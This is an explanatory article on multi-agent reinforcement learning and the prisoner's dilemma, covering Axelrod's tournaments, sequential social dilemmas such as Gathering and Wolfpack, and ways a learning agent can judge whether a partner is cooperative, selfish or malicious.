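# How reinforcement learning agents with separate goals judge whether others are cooperative, selfish or malicious

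## Background: learning agents that share a world but not a goal

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of computer programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared world. In some applications, all the agents work for a common reward. When each has its own reward instead, an agent cannot fix in advance how best to behave, because that depends on the agent it meets. A cooperative partner returns help, a selfish one takes what it can for itself, and a malicious one tries to do damage. The methods for telling such partners apart draw on a few ideas from reinforcement learning and on much older research on a two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma.

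### Reward, policy and value

An agent that acts alone observes the state of its world at each step and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim of training is to find a policy with which the agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

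Later rewards normally count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod gives two reasons for discounting: players care less about distant payoffs, and the interaction might end at any time.

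The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The Q function Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and only then follows the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives V(s) as the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the probability that the policy picks each one. The difference between two Q values in the same state is therefore how much expected reward the agent gains or loses by choosing one action over the other. Several methods for judging a partner make the same calculation for the partner's actions.

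Q-learning is a standard way to find these numbers. The agent keeps an estimate of Q, in a table or a neural network, and corrects it after each step. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket holds the gap between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. For a single agent with finitely many states and actions, mathematicians have proved that the estimates converge to the right values, given suitable choices of α. The proof needs a world whose rules stay put.

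### Several agents, several rewards

A second learner breaks that condition. As the second learner improves, the same actions by the first agent lead to different results. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this instability among the field's basic difficulties.

The usual model for several agents is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state once all agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. For two agents, the reward of agent i is R_i(s, a₁, a₂), so one agent's reward can depend on the other's action. Its value function, V_i(s, π₁, π₂), depends on both policies, so a policy has a value only with a given partner. A best response is a policy that gives the agent the highest possible value against a particular partner policy,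 and two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium.

The problem is harder or easier depending largely on how the agents' rewards relate. Two agents that always receive the same reward are a team, and one can treat them as a single decision-maker controlling both. Learning can still be difficult because the agents can't tell from a shared reward which of them earned it, but neither has reason to doubt the other's aims. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so an agent can safely plan for the most damaging reply, as a chess player does. Most situations fall between these extremes. Du and colleagues call them mixed-motive, meaning that each agent has its own reward and the rewards partly agree and partly conflict.

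Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, has produced strong programs for zero-sum games such as backgammon and Go, and good partners for games where the only difficulty is coordination. It has more trouble with games between these extremes, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests partly conflict.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

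| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (S = 0), the temptation to defect against a cooperator (T = 4) and the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1). An agent earns one point more by defecting whatever its partner does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, so two players who each choose their best reply get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2 per round, which is also less than they would get from mutual cooperation.

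Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is a preference for exploiting a cooperator over cooperating with them (T > R), and fear is a preference for mutual defection over being exploited (P > S). A game is a social dilemma if at least one of these motives is present and mutual cooperation is still the better joint outcome. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. They extend the idea to sequential social dilemmas, where cooperating takes a course of behaviour rather than a single choice.

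Repeating the game changes the analysis only if the players do not know which round is the last, because then defecting now can reduce a player's reward later. If they know when the game ends, defecting is the best choice in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The simplest policy that exploits an unknown end is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

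Consider a partner that faces tit-for-tat. If it always cooperates it earns 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. If it always defects it earns 4 once and 1 ever after, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more. Alternating between defection and cooperation gives the same threshold, and Axelrod showed that these two are the only challengers one has to check. (The tournaments described below used T = 5, which raises the threshold to 2/3.)

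Axelrod proved that when the future matters enough, no policy, including tit-for-tat, is best against every partner. Two partners are enough to show this. One always defects, and the other cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.9, the agent does best against the first by always defecting, for a total of 10, and against the second by always cooperating, for a total of 30. The agent must choose its first move before it has any evidence of which partner it faces, and wrongly defecting loses far more than wrongly cooperating. Cooperating once with the constant defector lowers the agent's total by 1 point, while defecting once against the unforgiving partner lowers it by 17, since the agent can then get at most 13.

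A third possible partner, one that always cooperates, makes the problem harder. A purely self-interested agent would earn 40 points by defecting against it every time. But as long as the agent cooperates, this partner behaves exactly like the unforgiving one, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting. If the partner is actually the unforgiving one, the agent loses those 17 points.

### Tit-for-tat and what it takes to do well

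Axelrod looked for good policies by experiment. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game, and played each one against every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won in a field of fourteen entries. Axelrod published the analysis and invited new entries. He received sixty-two, and tit-for-tat won again.

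Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it is never the first to defect. It is provocable, answering a defection at once, so exploiting it is not worthwhile. It is forgiving, returning to cooperation as soon as its partner does. And it is clear, so a partner can work out how it behaves and adjust. In the first tournament, niceness alone separated the top eight entries from the rest.

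A game between tit-for-tat and an entry named JOSS best shows the value of forgiveness. JOSS also played tit-for-tat, except that it defected one time in ten after its partner had cooperated. It first did so on the sixth move. Tit-for-tat retaliated, JOSS retaliated for that, and the two took turns defecting. A second unprovoked defection by JOSS, on move 25, locked them into mutual defection for the rest of the 200 moves. They finished with 236 and 241 points, whereas steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

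One entry in that first tournament, DOWNING, tried to model its partner, as later learning agents do with neural networks. It kept two running estimates: how often the partner cooperated after DOWNING had cooperated, and how often after DOWNING had defected. If the two were close, the partner was evidently unresponsive and defection scored better. If they were far apart, cooperation usually scored better. DOWNING began with both estimates at one half, which assumed an unresponsive partner, so it defected on its first two moves and many partners punished it. It came tenth. Axelrod calculated that with a more hopeful starting assumption it would have won by a wide margin. Yet revised versions entered the second tournament and finished in the bottom half, partly because their more generous assumptions left them open to another entry, TESTER, which defected early to see whether its partners would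 retaliate and exploited those that did not.

Later work has somewhat weakened tit-for-tat's reputation. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed data from the first tournament and found that the result depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the exact payoffs. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving 1980s code and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. The original set of entries suited it, since the average entry cooperated three-quarters of the time and many entrants had designed their programs with tit-for-tat in mind.

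Tit-for-tat's main weakness is noise. If a single move comes out wrong, two tit-for-tat players fall into the same alternating retaliation as JOSS did, and with the payoffs above each averages 2 per round instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues flipped one move in a hundred at random, tit-for-tat lost first place. One of the entries that overtook it, by Otto Borufsen, had come third in the original contest. It plays much like tit-for-tat, with extra moves for breaking out of retaliation, but every 25 rounds it checks how often the partner has cooperated and switches to defection if the partner looks random or very uncooperative. In a field of 272 programs it came sixteenth, the best of the original entries, and most of the programs above it had been trained automatically. The comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, who had no reason to prepare for noise, but it suggests that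 checking the partner's record occasionally is worth the added complexity when partners vary and moves sometimes come out wrong.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, reach a similar view after comparing 195 policies across some 45,600 tournaments. No policy did well everywhere. They keep Axelrod's advice to be nice and provocable, add generosity where there is noise, and reject his warnings against envy and cleverness, finding that cleverness and a little envy of the partner's score do no harm. Finally, they advise adapting to the other players, since the best performers cooperated about as often as the field around them did.

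### Meeting an unknown partner

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extended Axelrod's question to learning agents. An agent can train on the game without limit, then plays it once with a partner it knows nothing about. They count the agent as successful if, like tit-for-tat, it cooperates with cooperators, avoids being exploited, recovers from mistakes, and is simple enough for a partner to see that cooperating is in its interest.

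Lerer and Peysakhovich found that agents trained by ordinary self-play can settle into constant defection more readily than into sustained cooperation, even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory. Part of the reason is that each learner usually treats the other as part of the environment, as in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, and does not reason about how its own behavior will change the other's.

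An agent also needs some record of the past to return cooperation for cooperation. The policies defined above depend only on the current state, which may not show what the partner did earlier. The record can be learned or can be a simple running total. Even with memory, constant defection by both sides remains an equilibrium.

Ad hoc teamwork, a neighbouring field, also prepares agents to work with strangers. The designer controls only one agent. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) points out that this agent must cope with new partners after little or no practice together, whereas agents in self-play adapt to each other. But the field mostly assumes that teammates will cooperate. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) names collaborative teammates as one of its key assumptions, and *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous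 Goals* (2026) observes that the vast majority of existing work gives the agent and all its teammates a single reward. If teammates may not be collaborative, the agent has to decide during play whether to cooperate at all.

To decide how to treat its partner, a learning agent needs three things that tit-for-tat takes as given. First, it needs a definition of cooperation, because in a world with many states and actions no single move is labelled cooperative. Second, it needs a way to judge the partner from observations that may be partial, noisy or ambiguous. Third, it needs a rule for choosing its response, including how long to keep retaliating.

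## What counts as cooperation when behaviour unfolds over time

Leibo and colleagues apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, because a single action may not show which an agent is doing. When two agents collect food on the same map, a step forward or a left turn is neither friendly nor hostile, and even a shot at the partner may be an accident. Leibo and colleagues add that cooperativeness comes in degrees, that each agent usually sees only part of the world, and that an agent can often see what its partner is starting to do and adjust before either has finished.

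### From payoffs to policies

Their definition starts from the matrix game, which is a social dilemma if its four payoffs meet these conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The fourth condition yields three classic games, depending on which motive is present.

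| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The difference matters to an agent judging its partner. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate has no reason to defect, but in the other two games it still has one.

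To carry the conditions over to a Markov game, Leibo and colleagues replace each payoff with a value. Take a cooperative policy πC, a defecting policy πD and a starting state s. Then, for the first agent,

R(s) = V₁(s, πC, πC)
S(s) = V₁(s, πC, πD)
T(s) = V₁(s, πD, πC)
P(s) = V₁(s, πD, πD)

and the second agent's values mirror these. A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, with no policy in both. It needs at least one state from which the four values meet the conditions above. The same Markov game can therefore be a dilemma under one choice of sets and not under another.

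The researcher fills the two sets by picking a number that describes behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks, and setting two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative and policies above the upper one as defecting. If the thresholds were 2 and 10 attacks per 100 steps, a policy that attacks 5 times per 100 steps would belong to neither set. Leibo and colleagues accept such gaps because they are deriving sharp labels from a graded quantity. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), which also trains a detector of cooperativeness, avoids the gaps by using a single set of policies ranked by how cooperative they are. Its πC only has to be more cooperative than its πD, so a fairly aggressive policy can count as cooperative if the other one is more aggressive.

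Nobody can calculate these values exactly except in small games, so Leibo and colleagues estimate them from simulated episodes. They draw a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player, run an episode for every pairing, and repeat with new draws until the average rewards settle. These averages form an empirical payoff matrix, which treats the choice of policy as one move made before the episode begins and leaves out any change of policy partway through.

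### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, rotate left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag the other player, who then leaves the game for a fixed time. Tagging earns no points, and its only benefit is that the tagger has the apples to itself until the other player returns. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Leibo and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million steps in each version of the game.

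The measure of defection was how often an agent fired while both players were in the game. A threshold of zero would be too strict, because even late in training the agents chose a random action one time in ten. With eight actions, that alone produces a shot about every 80 steps.

Slower apple regrowth made the agents fire more, and so did longer removals of tagged players, which make a successful attack worth more. These differences mostly appeared early in training and lasted. For the payoff matrix, Leibo and colleagues took their cooperators from versions with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defectors from versions with scarce apples and long removals. So in practice they classified each policy by its training conditions, on the grounds that the cooperators fired little and the defectors fired a lot.

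Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to remove the rival by tagging it and then take every apple. Fear arises because a peaceful agent facing a tagger never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two taggers tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

In Wolfpack, by contrast, it is cooperation that takes effort. Two agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a set distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The rule reflects the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, which two wolves can keep away. The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so it is 1 for wolves that always capture alone and 0 for wolves that always capture together. A larger team bonus or a wider radius led to more joint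 captures. As these settings varied, the empirical matrices included all three classic games.

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) followed the same procedure in a gridworld Stag Hunt. Two agents on a five-by-five grid get 25 points each for reaching the stag together and 2 for reaching a plant, while an agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1. In one version of the game, the average rewards over 5,000 episodes were as follows, with the agent's reward first and its partner's second.

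| | Partner plays a cooperative policy | Partner plays a defecting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a cooperative policy | 15.29, 15.26 | 0.49, 1.88 |
| Agent plays a defecting policy | 2.02, 0.24 | 1.98, 1.99 |

For the first agent, R = 15.29, S = 0.49, T = 2.02 and P = 1.98. The first three conditions hold easily. T is far below R, so there is no greed, but P is above S, so there is fear, and the matrix is a Stag Hunt as intended. R is well below the 25 points that two perfect hunters would get. An empirical matrix depends on which policies were trained, so better cooperators would change it.

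### What made agents defect

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents and found that in both games, more patient ones, meaning those with a higher discount factor γ, defected more readily. This is surprising because in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player facing tit-for-tat does best to cooperate only if γ is high enough. Their likely explanation for Gathering is that tagging takes time now but brings extra apples later. With γ = 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is still worth 0.78 of an apple now, but with γ = 0.9 it is worth only 0.07, so attacking hardly seems worthwhile. When apples appeared faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents left each other alone.

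Patience can also make Q-learners more cooperative. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents have reputations that build up over time, and raising γ at a fixed learning rate greatly increased cooperation. The two results are compatible if the effect of patience depends on which behaviour brings the delayed reward, since both a good reputation and a rival's absence bring rewards later. Patience is therefore a poor clue to whether an unknown partner will cooperate.

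Each agent learns from a stored batch of recent experience. Enlarging the batch from 100,000 to a million steps reduced defection in both games. Leibo and colleagues think this is because each agent learns from more experience of the other, which helps with dodging the beam more than aiming it in Gathering, and helps the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In each game, the larger network helped with the behaviour that was harder to learn. In Gathering this was aggression, because hitting a moving rival is difficult, while collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on what the other agent does. In Wolfpack it was cooperation, which requires an agent to take account of a partner that a lone hunter can ignore. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), the researchers'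 summary for a general audience, adds that the effect in Gathering held at every level of scarcity. The payoff matrix can't predict the opposite effects in the two games, because both contain prisoner's dilemmas and a model that kept only the four payoffs would treat them as the same situation.

### Agents with no model of each other

None of these agents represented its partner as having aims. Each treated its partner as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exact only while the partner's policy stays fixed. Leibo and colleagues made the simplification deliberately, because they wanted to find out what behaviour emerges from a given learning rule, not to design a better one.

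The agents keep no record of earlier moves during play, so they can't reciprocate as tit-for-tat does. The experiments show how scarcity and patience can turn self-interested learners into attackers, but not how an agent should respond when attacked.

Agents that learn without a model of their partner can also come to depend on the particular partner they trained with. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports an experiment that trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. In a laser-tag game, pairs that had not trained together earned 34 to 72 per cent less than pairs that had, depending on the map. In a version of Gathering without tagging, they earned only 0.3 per cent less, presumably because collecting apples there takes no coordination. The same effect could distort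 an empirical payoff matrix, which is built by pairing cooperators and defectors from separate training runs. Some of what a cooperator loses against a defector may be due to unfamiliarity rather than exploitation.

### Where the labels mislead

The definition works best when cooperation takes one obvious form, but even in Wolfpack it took two. Some wolves first found each other and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. Counting the wolves involved in each capture includes both forms, but an agent that expects a partner to join it at the start might mistake a waiting wolf for an uncooperative one.

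In Gathering, counting how often agents fire their beams lumps together policies that differ a good deal. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write policies as program code for a ten-agent version of the game. One policy gave each agent the apples it could reach before anyone else, redrew these territories as agents moved, and never fired. Another split the map into fixed vertical strips but kept elaborate rules for shooting at rivals. Gallego also tested a simple hand-written policy that walks to the nearest apple and never fires. Ten agents using it collected a total of 1.29 apples per step, against 4.59 for the best set of machine-written policies. The hand-written policy counts as fully cooperative by beam use, yet its agents mostly get in each other's way. All ten agents ran the same code in every test, so the results don't show how well any of these policies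 would do against a defector.

A more serious difficulty is that attacks sometimes benefit the group. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used a game much like Gathering, except that apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back in a patch that has been picked bare. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents learned to stop firing their tagging beams and to harvest more efficiently. They became so efficient that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they began to tag each other, first over scarce apples and then over plentiful ones, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Tagged agents can't pick apples, so the fighting reduced the pressure on the supply.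 When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. Judged only by how rarely they fired, the agents would have seemed highly cooperative at about the time they were destroying their food supply.

A four-cell matrix can't represent more than two players. Perolat and colleagues instead plot the average reward for each of two choices against the number of other agents making one of them. In their game, an individual got a higher average reward by tagging than by not tagging, whatever the others did, but the average reward for the whole group was highest when seven agents refrained and the rest tagged. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments, still defines the many-player dilemma by counting cooperators and comparing their average payoff with that of defectors.

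The labels also depend on what an agent has learned. Tagging is hard in Gathering, so an agent that has not learned to aim will look cooperative, even if it would tag others once it could. In the gridworld Stag Hunt, agents can look selfish because they have not learned to cooperate. Yasir and colleagues trained agents in eight versions with identical rewards, varying where the agents and the stag started and how the stag moved. In five versions the agents often hunted together. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they settled for plants, and neither longer training nor different settings helped. When the researchers first trained agents without the reward for plants, the agents learned to hunt in those three versions too, and they continued to earn much more after the reward was restored. The original agents had "defected" because they had not found the better policy, which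 left both them and their partners worse off. Retaliating against such a partner would make little sense, because it gains nothing by defecting.

One alternative is to judge cooperation by results. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, keep the two sets of policies in their formal definition, but require that the total reward of all agents rises whenever one of them switches from defecting to cooperating. In their experiments, they count a group as fully cooperative if it earns about as much in total as agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards, and set no threshold on behaviour. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses no labelled sets. It divides the highest total value the agents could reach by the total they reach in equilibrium, and calls the game a social dilemma if this ratio,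 known as the price of anarchy, exceeds 1.

Judging by totals would have detected the peaceful agents that stripped the map of resources. It also means the researcher doesn't have to guess in advance which action is hostile. But a total describes the whole group, and an agent deciding how to treat one partner needs to know how much that partner contributed to it. That seems hard to work out without some measure of individual behaviour or its effects.

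### Unequal agents

Leibo and colleagues assume that both agents receive the same value, R(s), from mutual cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and gives each agent i its own R_i, S_i, T_i and P_i. All four conditions must hold for each agent separately. The dilemma is asymmetric if, in some state that meets the conditions, at least one of the four values differs between two agents. The fourth condition, as they write it, requires either greed for both agents or fear for both. A game in which one agent has only greed and the other only fear would therefore not count as a dilemma, although each agent has a reason to defect.

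They use prison sentences, written as negative numbers of years, to illustrate the problem. Prisoner j has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to j's sentence in every outcome.

| | j cooperates | j defects |
|---|---|---|
| i cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| i defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Suppose i cooperates and j defects. Prisoner i is exploited and gets three years, while j gets its best possible outcome but still serves five. Comparing only the sentences would suggest that j was the one wronged. Demir and colleagues correct for this by scaling each result to the agent's own range of payoffs. They subtract the agent's worst payoff and divide by the difference between its best and worst. Prisoner i then scores 0 and j scores 1, which shows that i was exploited.

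The mistake matters in practice because some methods of encouraging cooperation compare agents' rewards. Inequity aversion trains each agent on its own reward minus two penalties, one for having recently received less than others and one for having received more. Social value orientation penalises an agent when the balance between its own recent rewards and the others' average departs from a target, which here is equality.

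Demir and colleagues tested inequity aversion and social value orientation in Harvest, a ten-agent apple game in which overpicking destroys the supply and agents can shoot each other out of play for 25 steps. Five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. The inequity aversion they had tuned for the ordinary game penalised being behind 60 times as heavily as being ahead. With this weighting, the low earners fell behind whatever they did, took heavy penalties and eventually stopped moving. Under social value orientation, which was meant to promote cooperation, the low earners singled out the high earners and shot them because that narrowed the gap.

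The other test was Coins, a two-player game in which an agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. In the unequal version, one agent gained 1.5 points per coin and lost 3 whenever its partner took one of its coins, while the other gained 0.5 and lost 1. Ordinary Q-learners took coins of both colours and averaged a reward of about zero, as expected if both agents take equal numbers of each colour. Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, but agents still took their partner's coins, especially the agent with the larger rewards.

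The revised methods compare each agent's recent reward with the range of its own past rewards. They give separate weights to different kinds of agent, usually holding advantaged agents to a stricter standard. Instead of having access to everyone's rewards, agents use estimates that they pass on when they come within sight of each other. With the revised inequity aversion, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own colour, and did so faster. In Harvest, the low earners became active again, and under the revised social value orientation they no longer singled out the high earners. The methods produced similar improvements in two other versions, where the agents earned equal rewards but their actions had unequal effects.

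The agents in these results all train under the same modified reward, with weights that the researchers set by hand for each kind of agent. An agent that meets a stranger would have to work out the stranger's range of possible rewards before it could judge whether an outcome was generous or greedy. The exchange of estimates also depends on agents reporting their own rewards truthfully, and a selfish partner may have good reason to misreport them.

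## Cooperative, selfish and malicious partners defined and told apart

"Cooperate" and "defect" describe what a policy does. How an agent should treat a partner also depends on the partner's goal, because different goals can lead to the same action. A partner that takes the last apple may be trying to get it for itself or to keep the agent from having it.

### One weight, three types

A simple way to describe a partner's aim is to suppose that it maximises

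own reward + w × the agent's reward

where w is a number. A partner with a clearly positive w is cooperative, one with w near 0 is selfish, and one with a clearly negative w is malicious. With w = 1 the partner maximises the sum of both rewards. With w = −1 it maximises the difference, so it will give up a point of its own if that costs the agent more than a point.

Economists and computer scientists have used this weight under several names. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, fitted it to people's choices in bargaining experiments and treated each player's weight as private information. Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, call it the player's attitude, which ranges from −1 to 1. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) gives each player a separate weight for every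 other player, so a player can be altruistic towards one and spiteful towards another. If weights differ in this way, a partner's kindness to others is weak evidence of how it will treat the agent.

Psychologists study this as social value orientation (SVO), a person's preference for how outcomes are split between themselves and someone else. They usually express it as an angle. On a graph with the person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis, the angle gives the direction in which the person would like to move, and w is the tangent of that angle.

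| Orientation | What the person maximises | Angle | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | the other's outcome | 90° | no finite value |
| Prosocial | the sum of both | 45° | 1 |
| Individualistic | their own outcome | 0° | 0 |
| Competitive | their own minus the other's | −45° | −1 |

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) estimates the angle from six choices about dividing money. The scores do not convert directly into w, because the six choices are not spread evenly around the circle, and a perfectly consistent competitor scores −16° rather than −45°. Across three measures, the paper classed about 59 per cent of a small sample as prosocial, 35 per cent as individualistic and 3 per cent as competitive.

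McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the angle to learning agents as a target, an approach that Demir and colleagues later revised. The observed angle is the arctangent of the other agents' average reward divided by the agent's own, and the agent trains on

own reward − c × |target angle − observed angle|

where c sets the strength of the penalty. This is not quite a weighted sum. Taken literally, the formula penalises even an agent with a target of 0° when others earn anything, whereas a partner with w = 0 would not care.

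McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five at a time, in two games. In HarvestPatch, as in Perolat and colleagues' game, a patch picked bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. They then examined one mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets spared the last apples more often and cleaned more of the river, though on the whole they acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. Orientation therefore showed in behaviour, at least on average over 100 episodes. All the targets lay between 0° and 90°, so none of the agents was malicious.

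### Share, Take or Wreck

Suppose a partner has three options. The last three columns give the value of each option to partners with different weights.

| Partner's choice | Partner gets | Agent gets | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Take | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wreck | 1 | −5 | −4 | 1 | 6 |

The cooperative partner shares, the selfish one takes and the malicious one wrecks. Let w be the weight a partner gives the agent's points relative to its own. If the partner shares instead of taking, it loses 1 point and the agent gains 3, so it prefers sharing if 3w is more than 1, or w is above 1/3. If it wrecks instead of taking, it gets 3 fewer points and the agent gets 5 fewer, so it prefers wrecking if w is below −0.6. When a partner takes, the agent can therefore infer only that w is between −0.6 and 1/3.

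An agent can tell a partner's type from its behaviour only in situations where the types would act differently. Without Wreck, the malicious partner compares 0 for sharing with 4 for taking, and takes, as the selfish one does. If Take is missing instead, the selfish partner shares, because 3 points are better than 1, and the agent could easily mistake it for a cooperative one.

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test for malice because selfish and malicious partners both defect in a single round. With the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 4 and 1), a partner that considers only that round cooperates if its w is above 1/3 and defects if it is below, whatever the agent does.

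Repeated play helps tell selfish partners from malicious ones. As shown earlier, tit-for-tat gives a selfish partner reason to cooperate if it is patient enough. A partner with w = −1 always defects, however patient it is, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0 to it, while exploiting the agent is worth 4 and being exploited is worth −4. People seem to differ in the same way. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, by Liu, Murphy and colleagues, cites earlier experiments in which prosocial and individualistic people came to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner and competitive people did not. However, playing tit-for-tat does not reveal milder malice. With γ = 0.9, any partner with w above about −0.81 does best to cooperate with tit-for-tat, including one with w = −0.7 that would choose Wreck in the game above.

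Liu and colleagues compared two questionnaires completed by the same 8,021 people, which gives a real-life example of removing Wreck. One questionnaire offers three options each time, such as 480 points for each person, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. These correspond to Share, Take and Wreck, and the choice changes from Share to Take at w = 0.3 and from Take to Wreck at w = −0.3. The other questionnaire, by Murphy and colleagues, has six items, four of which have no separate competitive option. In one of those four, people keep between 50 and 100 points and the other person gets 150 minus that amount, so individualists and competitors both keep 100.

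Of the people each questionnaire could classify, the first identified 13.7 per cent as competitors and the second only 2.7 per cent. When an item gave competitors no distinct choice, they mostly answered much as individualists did. The missing options probably don't explain the whole gap, because the questionnaires also turn answers into categories differently.

One of the six items is especially good at detecting malice. It fixes a person's own payoff at 85 and lets them set the other's anywhere from 15 to 85, so even a slightly negative w should show in their choice. An agent could learn a lot from similar moments in a game, when a partner's choice affects the agent's payoff but not the partner's own. Damer and Gini had agents play a series of randomly generated games and found that the agents estimated an opponent's attitude more accurately when the opponent had more actions to choose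 from, because each choice then meant rejecting more alternatives.

### Partners that only look like defectors

These thresholds assume that the partner always picks the option it values most. Researchers commonly allow for mistakes by assuming that it picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, a selfish partner wrecks about 3.5 per cent of the time, while a clumsy cooperator with w = 1 and β = 0.1 wrecks about 17 per cent. An agent that only counted hostile acts would therefore judge the cooperator to be much worse than the selfish partner.

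The clumsy cooperator also hurts itself when it wrecks, which makes it look less selfish, but a malicious partner accepts the same loss. A better test is how often each wrecks as the possible damage grows, since in this model the clumsy cooperator does so less often and the malicious partner more often. The test would not help with Yasir and colleagues' stag hunters, whose problem was incomplete learning rather than occasional slips.

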